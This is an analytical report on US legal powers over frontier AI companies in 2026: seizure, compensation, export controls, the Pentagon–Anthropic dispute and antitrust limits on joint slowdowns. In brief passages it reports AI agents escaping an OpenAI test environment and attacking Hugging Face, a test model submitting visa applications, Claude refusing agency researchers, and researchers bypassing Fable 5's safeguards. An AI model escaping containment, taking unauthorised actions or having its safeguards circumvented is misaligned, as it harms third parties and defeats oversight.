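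Courts have also limited how presidents can use the Act. In 2020 federal judges blocked the first Trump administration's attempt to use it against the video app TikTok, partly because Congress had protected the exchange of informational materials. In 2026 the Supreme Court struck down emergency tariffs imposed under the same Act. A company facing a freeze could cite these rulings, though judges usually defer more to a president when the foreign threat is real and recent.

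### Occupying a plant

Congress let the 1950 requisition power lapse but left an older one in place. Under section 18 of the Selective Service Act of 1948, the president can order articles or materials that Congress has authorised exclusively for the armed forces or the atomic energy programme. If the producer refuses, the president can take possession of the plant and run it to fill the order, paying fair compensation.

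If the president used this power on an AI company, a data centre would plausibly count as a "facility". It is less clear that a model is an article or material, and a general-purpose model sold to millions of customers is hard to describe as something for the armed forces' exclusive use. A special military version would fit better. Even then, the president would get only temporary possession for one purpose, and the shareholders would still own the company. The Communications Act grants a comparable wartime power over wire communication facilities, which government lawyers might try to stretch to cover data centres. Agencies can use ordinary condemnation laws to take land for authorised public purposes, possibly including the land under a data centre, but not to take the weights or the staff.

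### The steel seizure case

President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills in 1952 without using any of these statutes, and the Supreme Court ruled in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that he had no authority to do so.

During the Korean War, American steelworkers and their employers could not agree on wages. A federal board recommended a wage rise, but the companies would not pay it unless they could raise prices by more than the government would allow. The union called a strike for 9 April 1952. On 8 April, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take possession of most of the country's steel mills. Little changed at the mills. Sawyer told the company presidents to carry on as managers for the United States, and the companies obeyed under protest and sued.

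Truman reported the seizure to Congress and said he would accept a different solution if it chose one, but Congress did not act. District judge David Pine ruled against him on 30 April. An appeals court suspended that ruling while the Supreme Court considered the case, and on 2 June the justices ruled six to three that the seizure was unlawful. The government returned the mills, and the workers went on strike for more than seven weeks.

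Justice Hugo Black wrote for the Court that a president's power must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. The 1948 law and Title II, which was then still in force, did allow seizures, but the government admitted that it had not met their conditions and called Title II's procedure too cumbersome. In 1947 Congress had considered letting presidents seize plants in labour disputes, but decided against it. The Court also held that Truman's role as commander-in-chief did not justify the seizure, because settling a labour dispute at home was a job for lawmakers. The three dissenters thought that the war and a long history of presidents acting first in emergencies justified a temporary seizure.

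Lawyers now rely less on Black's opinion than on Justice Robert Jackson's concurrence. Jackson sorted presidential acts into three groups according to Congress's position. A president's power is strongest when Congress has authorised the act. When Congress has been silent, the president is in a "zone of twilight" where the result may depend on events. A president's power is weakest when he acts against the will of Congress, and he can then win only if the Constitution gives the power to him alone. Jackson put the steel seizure in the third group.

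Suppose a future president seizes a frontier company:

- **With Congress.** A statute authorises the seizure. Courts would ask only whether the federal government as a whole may do this, and they would mostly say yes, provided it pays the owners. The free-speech argument would remain for orders about what the model says.
- **Without Congress.** No statute covers the case. Imagine that a model is attacking power grids, its owner has lost control of it, and officials occupy the data centre for three days to shut it down. A judge might well allow that. A president who kept the company for a year afterwards would have a much weaker case.
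- **Against Congress.** The president ignores conditions that Congress has set, or takes a company after Congress has refused him the power. He would very probably lose, as Truman did.

It is hard to say which category a seizure would fall into today. Opponents would argue that it falls into the third, because Congress gave presidents a requisition power, let it expire and has since renewed the rest of the Act dozens of times without restoring it, while leaving strict conditions on the 1948 power. Government lawyers would reply that Congress does not forbid something by letting a temporary law expire. They could cite *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), in which the Court let the president suspend Americans' claims against Iran, though no statute specifically authorised it, because Congress had long accepted similar settlements. But Congress has no comparable history of accepting peacetime seizures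 of American technology companies, so the opponents probably have the better argument.

The timing of a court ruling could matter more than the legal doctrine behind it. The government held the steel mills for 55 days and then returned them largely unchanged. If officials copied an AI company's weights in the first week, a court could order them two months later to delete the copies, but it could not undo what they had learned or easily check that every copy was gone.

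### What the owners would be paid

The Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property for public use. This usually means market value at the time of the taking. The government does not have to pay first, and courts rarely block an authorised taking if the owners can sue for payment afterwards.

The duty to compensate owners covers more than buildings. After the Army took over a laundry during the Second World War, the Supreme Court held in *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949) that the owners were owed compensation for the customers they had lost. In *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951), the government had to cover a mine's operating losses from wage increases the government had ordered while it controlled the mine. The Court recognised trade secrets as property in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), so a company that lost exclusive control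 of its model weights could probably claim compensation even if it kept its own copy. Spencer Ackerman's proposal to pay the owners nothing would therefore fail in court unless the Constitution changed.

Regulation that delays a model's release lowers the company's value without taking its property outright. When owners seek compensation, courts weigh the economic loss, what investors could reasonably expect and the kind of government action, and owners usually lose. A government that wants control at low cost therefore has a reason to regulate the company rather than take ownership.

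Officials might also hope to lower a company's price by threatening to take it over. The usual rule on compensation disregards changes in value that the taking itself causes. But owners would have to prove which losses came from the threat and which from, say, a rival's better model, and that could take years.

AI company valuations also go out of date quickly. Bloomberg Law's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth’s Anthropic Threat* (2026) described Anthropic as a $380 billion company in February, nine months before its record share offering. The table therefore uses three assumed values for Anthropic and OpenAI combined, and compares the cost with annual federal spending of about $7 trillion, roughly the fiscal year 2025 level.

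| Assumed value of both companies | Cost of buying all of both | Share of annual federal spending | Cost of buying half of both | Share of annual federal spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | $1 trillion | 14% | $500 billion | 7% |
| $2 trillion | $2 trillion | 29% | $1 trillion | 14% |
| $3 trillion | $3 trillion | 43% | $1.5 trillion | 21% |

These prices exclude the premium of 20 to 40 per cent over the market price that buyers of whole companies commonly offer shareholders. A 30 per cent premium would add $600 billion to the full purchase in the middle row. The government would get valuable shares in return, but it would have to borrow the money first and could lose much of it if the researchers left.

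The cost of a 50% stake depends on who sells it. If the government buys half the existing shares in the middle row, it pays current shareholders $1 trillion. If the companies instead issue as many new shares as already exist, the government pays them $2 trillion for its half, which they can spend on chips. Stakes in Google's and Meta's AI divisions would be harder to price because those divisions have no share price of their own.

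A president does not have this kind of money to spend. Justice William Douglas reasoned in his *Youngstown* concurrence that because the government must pay for what it seizes, and only Congress can raise the money, only Congress can authorise a seizure. At these prices, his argument matters in practice even to a president who thinks the courts would let him act.

### What only Congress could do

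Congress could restore the requisition power, require a licence for every large training run, or give an agency a permanent veto over releases. The Cairo Review notes that the June 2026 executive order avoided licensing. The government would need legislation to merge the frontier companies into a single project against their will, charter a public corporation to run it and pay the shareholders. Congress has taken a technology out of private hands before, through the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which gave the government ownership of the country's fissile material and ended private patents on atomic weapons.

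The government can also force a sale. A 2024 law required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell its American business or face a ban, and the Supreme Court unanimously upheld it in January 2025. An appeals court had already rejected the claim that Congress was unlawfully punishing a named company. But the judges relied heavily on the danger of foreign control, so an American-owned company would have a better chance of resisting a similar law.

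Congress might try to avoid paying compensation by taxing the companies and accepting shares as payment. Courts rarely treat a tax as a taking, but a tax of half the shares in two or three companies would look much like one. Opponents would also argue that the Constitution requires direct taxes, which include taxes on property, to be divided among the states in proportion to population.

Congress could pass a statute transferring an AI company's shares, model weights and data centres to an agency, but it could not order the company's civilian researchers to keep working there. The Thirteenth Amendment forbids forced labour, with narrow exceptions such as military service.

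## How much control has the US government taken so far?

In 2026 the US government used its powers over AI companies mostly on Anthropic. The Pentagon threatened to force the company to provide its services, then shut it out of military contracts. A Commerce Department order, in force for 18 days, led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models. Officials have dealt with the other frontier companies mainly through requests and voluntary agreements. The government owns shares in many businesses, but its interest in owning part of an AI company has led only to talks and proposals.

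### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract in July 2025 with the Pentagon, which the administration now calls the Department of War. They then disputed how the military could use Anthropic's Claude models. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes.

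Anthropic argued that current models are not reliable enough to fire weapons without a person in charge, and that surveillance law has not caught up with AI that can assemble scattered data into a picture of someone's life. The Pentagon answered that the law already limits what the military may do and that a supplier should not add its own limits. The practical stakes may have been small, since the Pentagon did not say that it planned either use, but the two sides still disagreed about who had the final say over how Claude could be used.

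In February the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act to order Anthropic to supply Claude on the Pentagon's terms. That would have been an unusually severe use of a priority order, the fourth rung on the ladder of control. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that on 3 March Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth instead declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk and barred its products from Pentagon contracts.

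The threat to order Anthropic to supply Claude implied that the military needed it, which is hard to reconcile with a ban meant to protect the military from it. An official could defend both by saying that Claude was valuable but unreliable as long as Anthropic set the terms. Either way, refusing would hurt Anthropic. The ban was also easier to defend legally, because a court is more likely to let the government stop buying a product than to let it force a company to make one.

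Hegseth relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts. It won in California, where a federal judge ruled on 27 August against the use of section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" might compromise a national-security system. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the judge also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy.

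On 25 September, the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one against Anthropic in a case concerning the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. As Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) points out, the Act covers manipulation by "any person", so the judges could accept that Anthropic was not an adversary and still uphold the ban. They also disagreed with the California judge about motive, concluding that Hegseth acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its public advocacy.

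The majority asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable. Steptoe lists the evidence that persuaded them: Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a possible military operation would break its terms of use. Pentagon officials feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer finds this evidence less persuasive, because Anthropic later resolved the refusals. The government had also dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after delivery, but the majority thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the 2018 Act required malicious intent.

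Anthropic has challenged the Washington ruling, and as of mid-November the ban under the 2018 Act was still in force. The ban covers only the Pentagon and contractors' work for it, so a contractor that makes aircraft may still use Claude to write its marketing copy. According to Mondaq, contractors have to remove Anthropic's products only when a contracting officer tells them to in writing.

The ban does not belong on the ladder, because refusing to buy something is not control. The Pentagon did not get an unrestricted Claude. But National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* notes that the government can now use the 2018 Act against American suppliers whose restrictions interfere with its operations. Every frontier company trains its own models and can influence what they refuse to do, so the court's reasoning could apply to any that insists on terms the Pentagon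 dislikes.

This is more frightening for a company that badly wants defence work. Anthropic held its record share offering about seven weeks after losing in Washington, with the ban still in place, so investors evidently thought it could manage without the Pentagon. A company built around military contracts would find it much harder to refuse.

### Early access to new models

The administration was gentler with the industry as a whole. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which sets up the voluntary process for showing new models to officials before release.

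According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, Trump was due to sign an earlier draft of the executive order on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks, his former AI adviser, raised concerns. BGR calls the final order a scaled-back version. But Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, found it nearly identical to a draft that Politico had published on 22 May, so Trump's staff either made the cuts within a day or changed little.

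The order is about cybersecurity, particularly models that can find and exploit flaws in software. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026) explains that the order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to develop classified tests of a model's hacking ability. The same agencies decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". They also had until 1 August to design the voluntary framework, under which developers would engage with the government before releasing a model.

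This is the mildest form of testing before release, the second rung of the ladder. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026) notes that the order expressly disclaims any authority to create licensing or preclearance requirements. Under the order alone, a company could decline to take part and release its model immediately.

Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) nevertheless treats the order as more than an invitation, because it sets up a permanent system for evaluating models. Once an agency has tests, staff and a threshold, Congress could make the process compulsory with a short amendment. The evaluations would also help officials identify models that worried them, and officials had other legal powers to act on what they learned, one of which they used ten days later.

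### The Fable 5 restriction

Anthropic released two versions of its newest model on 9 June. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of trusted partners could use it, for defensive cybersecurity.

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, which required a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could have access to either model. The rule covered foreign nationals inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It could not reliably check its users' nationality that quickly, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

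The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get round Fable 5's safeguards. Their method got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick said he feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models.

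Anthropic thought the danger was minor. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same day, said that other public models could find the same flaws without any bypass. The company later tested the exploit in the Amazon report and found that every model it tried could reproduce it, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had a lot of money at stake in that conclusion. It also reported that the Commerce Department's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, considered the safeguards extraordinarily strong. If the company's account is right, the restriction removed very little hacking ability from the world, though officials acting on a Friday afternoon might not have known that.

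#### Who decided, and on what authority?

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company privately that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, later denied that the decision was "based on a phone call", according to S&P Global, and said officials had evaluated the risk. He also said such letters do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. Commerce could therefore act alone and within hours.

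Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter: a section of the Export Control Reform Act on interim controls over emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation on exports that could end up with military intelligence services in certain countries. Neither fits the licence requirement well. The regulation concerns a short list of countries, but Lutnick's requirement covered foreigners of every nationality, including Canadians.

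More fundamentally, this may not be an export at all. When someone abroad types a question into Fable 5, they receive an answer, not the model. The export-control bureau said in three opinions between 2009 and 2014 that remote access to software is not an export unless the underlying technology or source code is transferred. Congress has been considering a bill to give the bureau power over remote access, which would be unnecessary if the bureau already had that power.

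Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the government's best reply, that access can amount to a transfer. A rival can send a model huge numbers of questions and use the answers to train a copy, a method called distillation, and Anthropic itself has warned that Chinese companies do this. Programmers can similarly sometimes recover source code from a finished program, yet the regulations don't treat giving that program to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. The essay concludes that the order's legal backing was novel and uncertain.

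On 18 June, members of Congress asked the Commerce Department to explain its authority (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Five days later Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. The department lifted the restriction a week after that, so the judge may have nothing left to decide. If so, the next company to receive such an order will, like Anthropic, have no court ruling on whether it is legal.

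#### How the restriction ended

The government eased the controls in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and "certain trusted partners" from the rule on Mythos 5, and the company restored that model for a group of American organisations that run or protect critical infrastructure. For the next four days officials were in effect deciding which customers could use a private company's product. On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

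In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for Fable, Mythos and future models, as DW reported from Lutnick's letter. Lutnick added that he could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes wider commitments. The company would give officials earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, assign staff to help with testing, and set aside significant computing power for government research. Much of this resembles what the June order invited companies to do voluntarily. Anthropic had already worked with government testers for nearly two years and might have agreed anyway, but it made these promises just after an order had kept its best products offline for more than two weeks.

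The company subject to the first American veto over a frontier model objected to the procedure. It said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process that Congress had written into law.

OpenAI had a similar experience, though it received no letter. It showed its next models to officials before launch and, at the government's request, released them first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI called this a short-term step. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) identifies the model as GPT-5.6. The request was not an order, but OpenAI received it while a competitor's best products were offline by government order.

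The Fable 5 restriction belongs on the third rung, a veto over release, although it was not formally a veto. The order did not restrict American users, but they lost access because Anthropic could not separate them from foreigners. A company that checked its customers' nationality could obey a similar order and keep selling to Americans, so the government's veto at home depends partly on companies lacking the software to make that check. The rule on foreign employees would still hurt such a company, because it would keep many researchers away from the model they were building.

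### The Super Intelligence Force

In early October Trump created a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, following the voluntary accord he had signed with technology executives in September. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported that he had put Clayton in charge. Clayton, a corporate lawyer who once led the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, had been Director of National Intelligence for two months. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* (2026) adds that the task force, which does no AI research of its own, has to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the government's role.

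The task force held its first official meeting on 15 October. According to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, it adopted a charter that started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle the technology. That period ends in mid-February 2027. The task force also asked the president's science advisers for a report on cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models. A White House account of the meeting did not mention any discussion of new laws or rules.

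The task force has been firmer in its public statements. That week its leaders warned companies that slow reporting and inadequate repairs "will not be tolerated", after a test model from Anthropic had submitted visa applications. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary and one of the vice-chairs, is building a system for companies to give early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. Anthropic would then be reporting its failures to a department that excludes it from contracts and that it is fighting in court.

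In November the Justice Department announced its own task force to coordinate investigations and lawsuits involving AI. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* describes a plan to protect American technology from misuse by foreign states, criminals and dishonest companies. The task force is also Clayton's main point of contact in the Justice Department. The warnings carry some weight because prosecutors can enforce existing law, but no existing law makes it a crime for a company to delay telling Clayton about a misbehaving model.

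Michael's reporting system would be on the lowest rung of the ladder, and would be voluntary unless Congress or an agency made it binding. President Biden's cancelled reporting rule went further legally. The task force could still matter a good deal, because it brings together intelligence, defence and cybersecurity officials, and its February recommendations could include some of the powers it has so far not addressed.

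### Intel and the offers of AI shares

The best-known American precedent for a state shareholding in technology is Intel. In August 2025 the government agreed to take 433.3 million new shares at $20.47 each, a 9.9 per cent stake. It funded the $8.9 billion purchase with grants it had already awarded to Intel under earlier programmes but not yet paid, so the company gave up shares for money it had expected to receive without doing so.

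The government received almost no formal power in return. It took no seat on Intel's board and no special right to information, and it agreed to vote with the board on most matters. It did get a warrant, which is an option to buy another 5 per cent of Intel's shares at a fixed price, but it can use this only if Intel stops owning at least 51 per cent of its chip manufacturing business. The warrant makes selling the factories more expensive for Intel but does not forbid it.

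Two weeks before the deal, Trump publicly demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign, but Tan kept his job. A president can put heavy pressure on a chief executive without the government owning any shares in the company. The stake may have given Trump a reason to want Tan to succeed.

OpenAI's reported offer of 5 per cent would give the government a smaller stake than it took in Intel, though in what may be a more valuable company, and the offer is still under discussion. Trump's idea of a "partnership" that pays dividends to Americans is even less definite. Officials used unpaid grants to acquire the Intel stake, which would be difficult to repeat at a frontier AI company because none has a comparable sum awaiting payment. The government would have to find the money to buy the shares or accept them as a gift.

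The dividends would be disappointing at first, because fast-growing companies usually pay none. If OpenAI were worth $1 trillion, a 5 per cent stake would be worth $50 billion. Even if the company paid out 1 per cent of its value each year, the government would receive $500 million, or about $1.50 for each American.

Senator Sanders's plan for the government to take half the shares, with votes and board seats, would create the largest state shareholding in the history of American technology, but it is still only a proposal. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsor will have to reintroduce it.

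The golden share in U.S. Steel instead gives the president a veto over decisions including moving the headquarters out of Pittsburgh, sending production or jobs abroad, cutting promised investment and closing plants before agreed dates. In September 2025 the veto reportedly worked without being formally used, when U.S. Steel dropped a plan to stop processing steel at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, after Lutnick told the company that Trump would not allow it.

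### What each kind of share would control

For an AI company, the useful comparison is between a passive 5 per cent stake, a voting 50 per cent stake and a golden share. The golden share in the table would give the government a veto over large training runs, model releases, the transfer of weights and a sale of the company. This list is hypothetical, because no frontier company has issued a golden share. The share would give the government no control over anything not on the list.

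| Decision | Passive 5% | Voting 50% | Golden share with a veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the directors | No say | Usually decisive | No say |
| Replacing the chief executive | No say | Through the directors | No say |
| Selling or merging the company | No say | Can block | Can block |
| Starting a large training run | No say | Through the directors | Can block but not order |
| Releasing a model | No say | Through the directors | Can block but not order |
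| Sending model weights abroad | No say | Through the directors | Can block |
| Supplying the military | No say | Through the directors | No say |
| Receiving profits | 5% of any dividend | 50% of any dividend | Nothing |

A golden share would have helped the government in one of its two disputes with Anthropic in 2026, and a passive 5 per cent stake would have helped in neither. In June the government wanted to stop Anthropic from offering Fable 5. A golden share would have let officials do so openly, without arguing that answering a foreigner's question is an export. In February the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to do something it had refused to do, and a golden share would not have helped because a veto can't make a company act.

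A 50 per cent voting stake might have worked in both disputes, but slowly. Shareholders elect directors, who appoint a chief executive, who decides what to release. The state could not have gone through these steps in the 90 minutes that the Commerce Department allowed in June. Directors also owe duties to the company, and the other shareholders could sue if the state's directors sacrificed the company's interests to please the Pentagon.

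Owning half the shares may also give the state less than half the control. With exactly 50 per cent of the votes, it could block a proposal but might tie when trying to pass one, though it would usually win at a company with many small shareholders, since some of them never vote. Meta would be harder to control because Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes through special shares that carry ten votes each, and Google's founders have a similar arrangement. Anthropic created a trust to choose most of its directors, and a non-profit foundation appoints OpenAI's. If a law transferred half of the ordinary shares but left these arrangements in place, the public would have much less than half the control despite receiving half the profits.

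So a government that cared mainly about preventing dangerous releases would get more from a golden share than from a stake worth hundreds of billions of dollars. The largest shareholding is useful to a government that wants to redirect a company's work or make money. A passive 5 per cent stake gives it a little money and, as critics of public ownership fear, a reason to treat the company leniently.

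### Which decisions does the government make now?

The government has openly overruled a frontier AI company only on who gets access to a model and when to release it. It did so once, through one department, for 18 days, and on legal grounds that many lawyers doubt. During that time it had some functional control over Anthropic. It still has part of that control, because Lutnick can reimpose the restriction and Anthropic has made promises about models it has not yet built.

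Most of the government's other actions amount to influence. The early-access order, OpenAI's staged release and the task force's warnings all depend on companies choosing to cooperate. The Pentagon's ban is a legally binding penalty, but Anthropic kept both of its restrictions on Claude despite it. If the government had functional control, Anthropic would have had to drop them. The shareholdings in AI companies and the plans for a single project are all still proposals.

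The government has moved up the ladder of control out of order. Its reporting system and pre-release tests are voluntary, but it has already used a veto, which is higher on the ladder and is its only binding step so far. It relied on an export law because it had no statute for the purpose. The lack of such a statute also explains why officials could act so quickly in June and why it is unclear whether they had the authority to do so.

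## What have the leading companies agreed, and how far does antitrust law let them go?

By early December 2026 the leading AI companies had agreed to share some safety information and, in an accord with President Trump, to strengthen their internal controls. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had all endorsed slowing down, and Anthropic and OpenAI had each held back some of their own work, but no known agreement required any company to train less or release later. Antitrust law may be part of the reason, because it can punish rivals for slowing down together, though each is free to slow down alone.

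### From the July incident to the September essay

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents escaped the test environment where OpenAI was measuring their hacking skills, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The law firm Holland & Knight, which has written a guide to the legal risks of pacing agreements, calls this the first verifiable case of a major laboratory losing control of its own model during a structured evaluation.

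A statement from the same month described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* (2026) reports that the leading labs signed it, but it appears to have been an open letter from employees, whose signatures do not commit their employers to ending the race.

On 12 September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposing three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Third, governments would seek a wider agreement that included China. Holland & Knight explains that, for the second step, Amodei had in mind checkpoints that a model must pass before further development, and possibly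 limits on training compute and on using AI to improve AI.

Amodei thought regulation would work best, because it also covers companies that refuse to cooperate. But he expected legislation to be slow. In the meantime, he said, companies "can and should voluntarily work together to set standards", according to *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express.

Amodei's rivals replied the same day. Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace itself and said OpenAI would give evaluators similar access. Elon Musk, whose company xAI many reports now call SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. But Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the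 whole plan. Musk later added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them is a much weaker idea than Amodei's, since a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

### Promises and proposals since September

The companies' heads signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to Associated Press. Amodei welcomed it but warned that a single company backing out of its voluntary commitments could endanger the public, as InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports.

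On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called on Congress to require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, to slow the use of new models in building their successors, and to tie progress in capabilities to progress in safety. Companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next one. Anthropic has delayed the first stage of training its next model from November to January and plans to try a 14-day wait of its own. According to InfoCom, dozens of Anthropic's technical staff have moved to safety and security work, and more than 100 others will follow.

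Hours later Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on superintelligence that could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. Developers would have to show sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. They favoured measuring capability with perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next word of a text, along with other tests. OpenAI said it would publish its own scores even though competitors could learn from them.

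Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that the essay gives governments no specific role and leaves open who would check compliance. Antitrust law would therefore affect the two proposals differently. If Congress orders every company to wait 90 days, rivals don't have to agree on anything. OpenAI's shared standards would need either a law or an agreement between competitors.

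Here is what the companies have done so far:

| Measure | Companies | Kind of commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing some safety information | Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body | Agreed between companies |
| Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Agreed with the president |
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic, then OpenAI | Promised separately |
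| Pausing training and evaluation of its most capable models in September | OpenAI | Done alone |
| Delaying the next model's training by at least six weeks | Anthropic | Done alone |
| Publishing perplexity scores | OpenAI | Promised alone |
| Slowing the growth of capabilities | Heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI | Endorsed only |
| Common limits on superintelligence | OpenAI | Proposed only |

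The companies come closest to cooperating directly through their information-sharing arrangement. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, found very few public details of how it works, and xAI was not a member of the forum. The promise of embedded evaluators is more ambitious, but the blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that the companies have not given them employees' full access, partly to protect trade secrets.

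### Why an agreement to slow down is suspect

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains trade, so courts condemn only the unreasonable ones. They treat some agreements as illegal per se, without asking about their effects or motives. These include agreements to fix prices or share out customers, and bare agreements to produce less. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

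Rivals who agree to produce less can usually charge more. If AI companies slowed down together, they might sell as many subscriptions as before, but customers would get weaker models for the same money than they otherwise would. Holland & Knight thinks a court could see a joint slowdown as a limit on output. The wording of an agreement would matter, because a promise to fund safety research jointly while each company chooses its own timetable looks very different from a promise to develop more slowly.

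An agreement does not have to be written or formal. Courts can infer one from what rivals say and do, although similar behaviour alone is not enough. Anthropic can lawfully delay a model for six weeks to protect the weights, but if it does so because OpenAI has promised to do the same, the delay may be part of an illegal agreement.

Companies that lose a private antitrust case pay three times the harm they caused. As an invented example, suppose a joint slowdown made each of 20 million subscriptions worth $2 a month less for a year. The subscribers would lose $480 million and could collect $1.44 billion in damages, the full amount from any one of the companies. The Justice Department can also prosecute the people involved, though it normally reserves criminal charges for plain price-fixing and similar schemes.

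### How courts treat safety arguments

The most awkward precedent for the AI companies is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). An engineers' society had barred its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering leads to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to weigh that danger, reasoning that Congress had chosen competition, so a defendant could not justify an agreement by arguing that competition itself was harmful. Amodei's case for coordination comes close to that argument, because he thinks competition pushes companies to develop AI faster than they can make it safe.

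The Court repeated the point in *NCAA v. Alston* (2021), a case about limits on what colleges could offer their athletes. It said that defendants who thought their industry deserved special treatment should ask Congress.

A company's lawyers would have to present safety as something that improves competition. They could argue that customers want safe models but can't tell which ones are safe, so a common test helps careful companies win business. They could also point to *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), in which the Court applied the rule of reason to limits on televised college football because sports teams need common rules to have a product at all. But the NCAA, the college sports association that had imposed the limits, still lost, and AI companies can sell their products without common rules.

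These arguments might protect a narrow rule, such as a promise not to release a model until it has passed a shared test for weapons knowledge. They would be much weaker as a defence of a general limit on how fast models may improve, since the whole purpose of such a limit is to make the companies compete less. Even the narrow rule would carry some risk if a judge thought each company could run the test and decide for itself whether to release a model.

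Judges also have reason to be suspicious of cooperation between competitors. The big American carmakers had a joint programme on pollution control that looked from outside like cooperation on a public problem. In 1969 the Justice Department accused them of using it to hold back the technology. They settled without admitting wrongdoing.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

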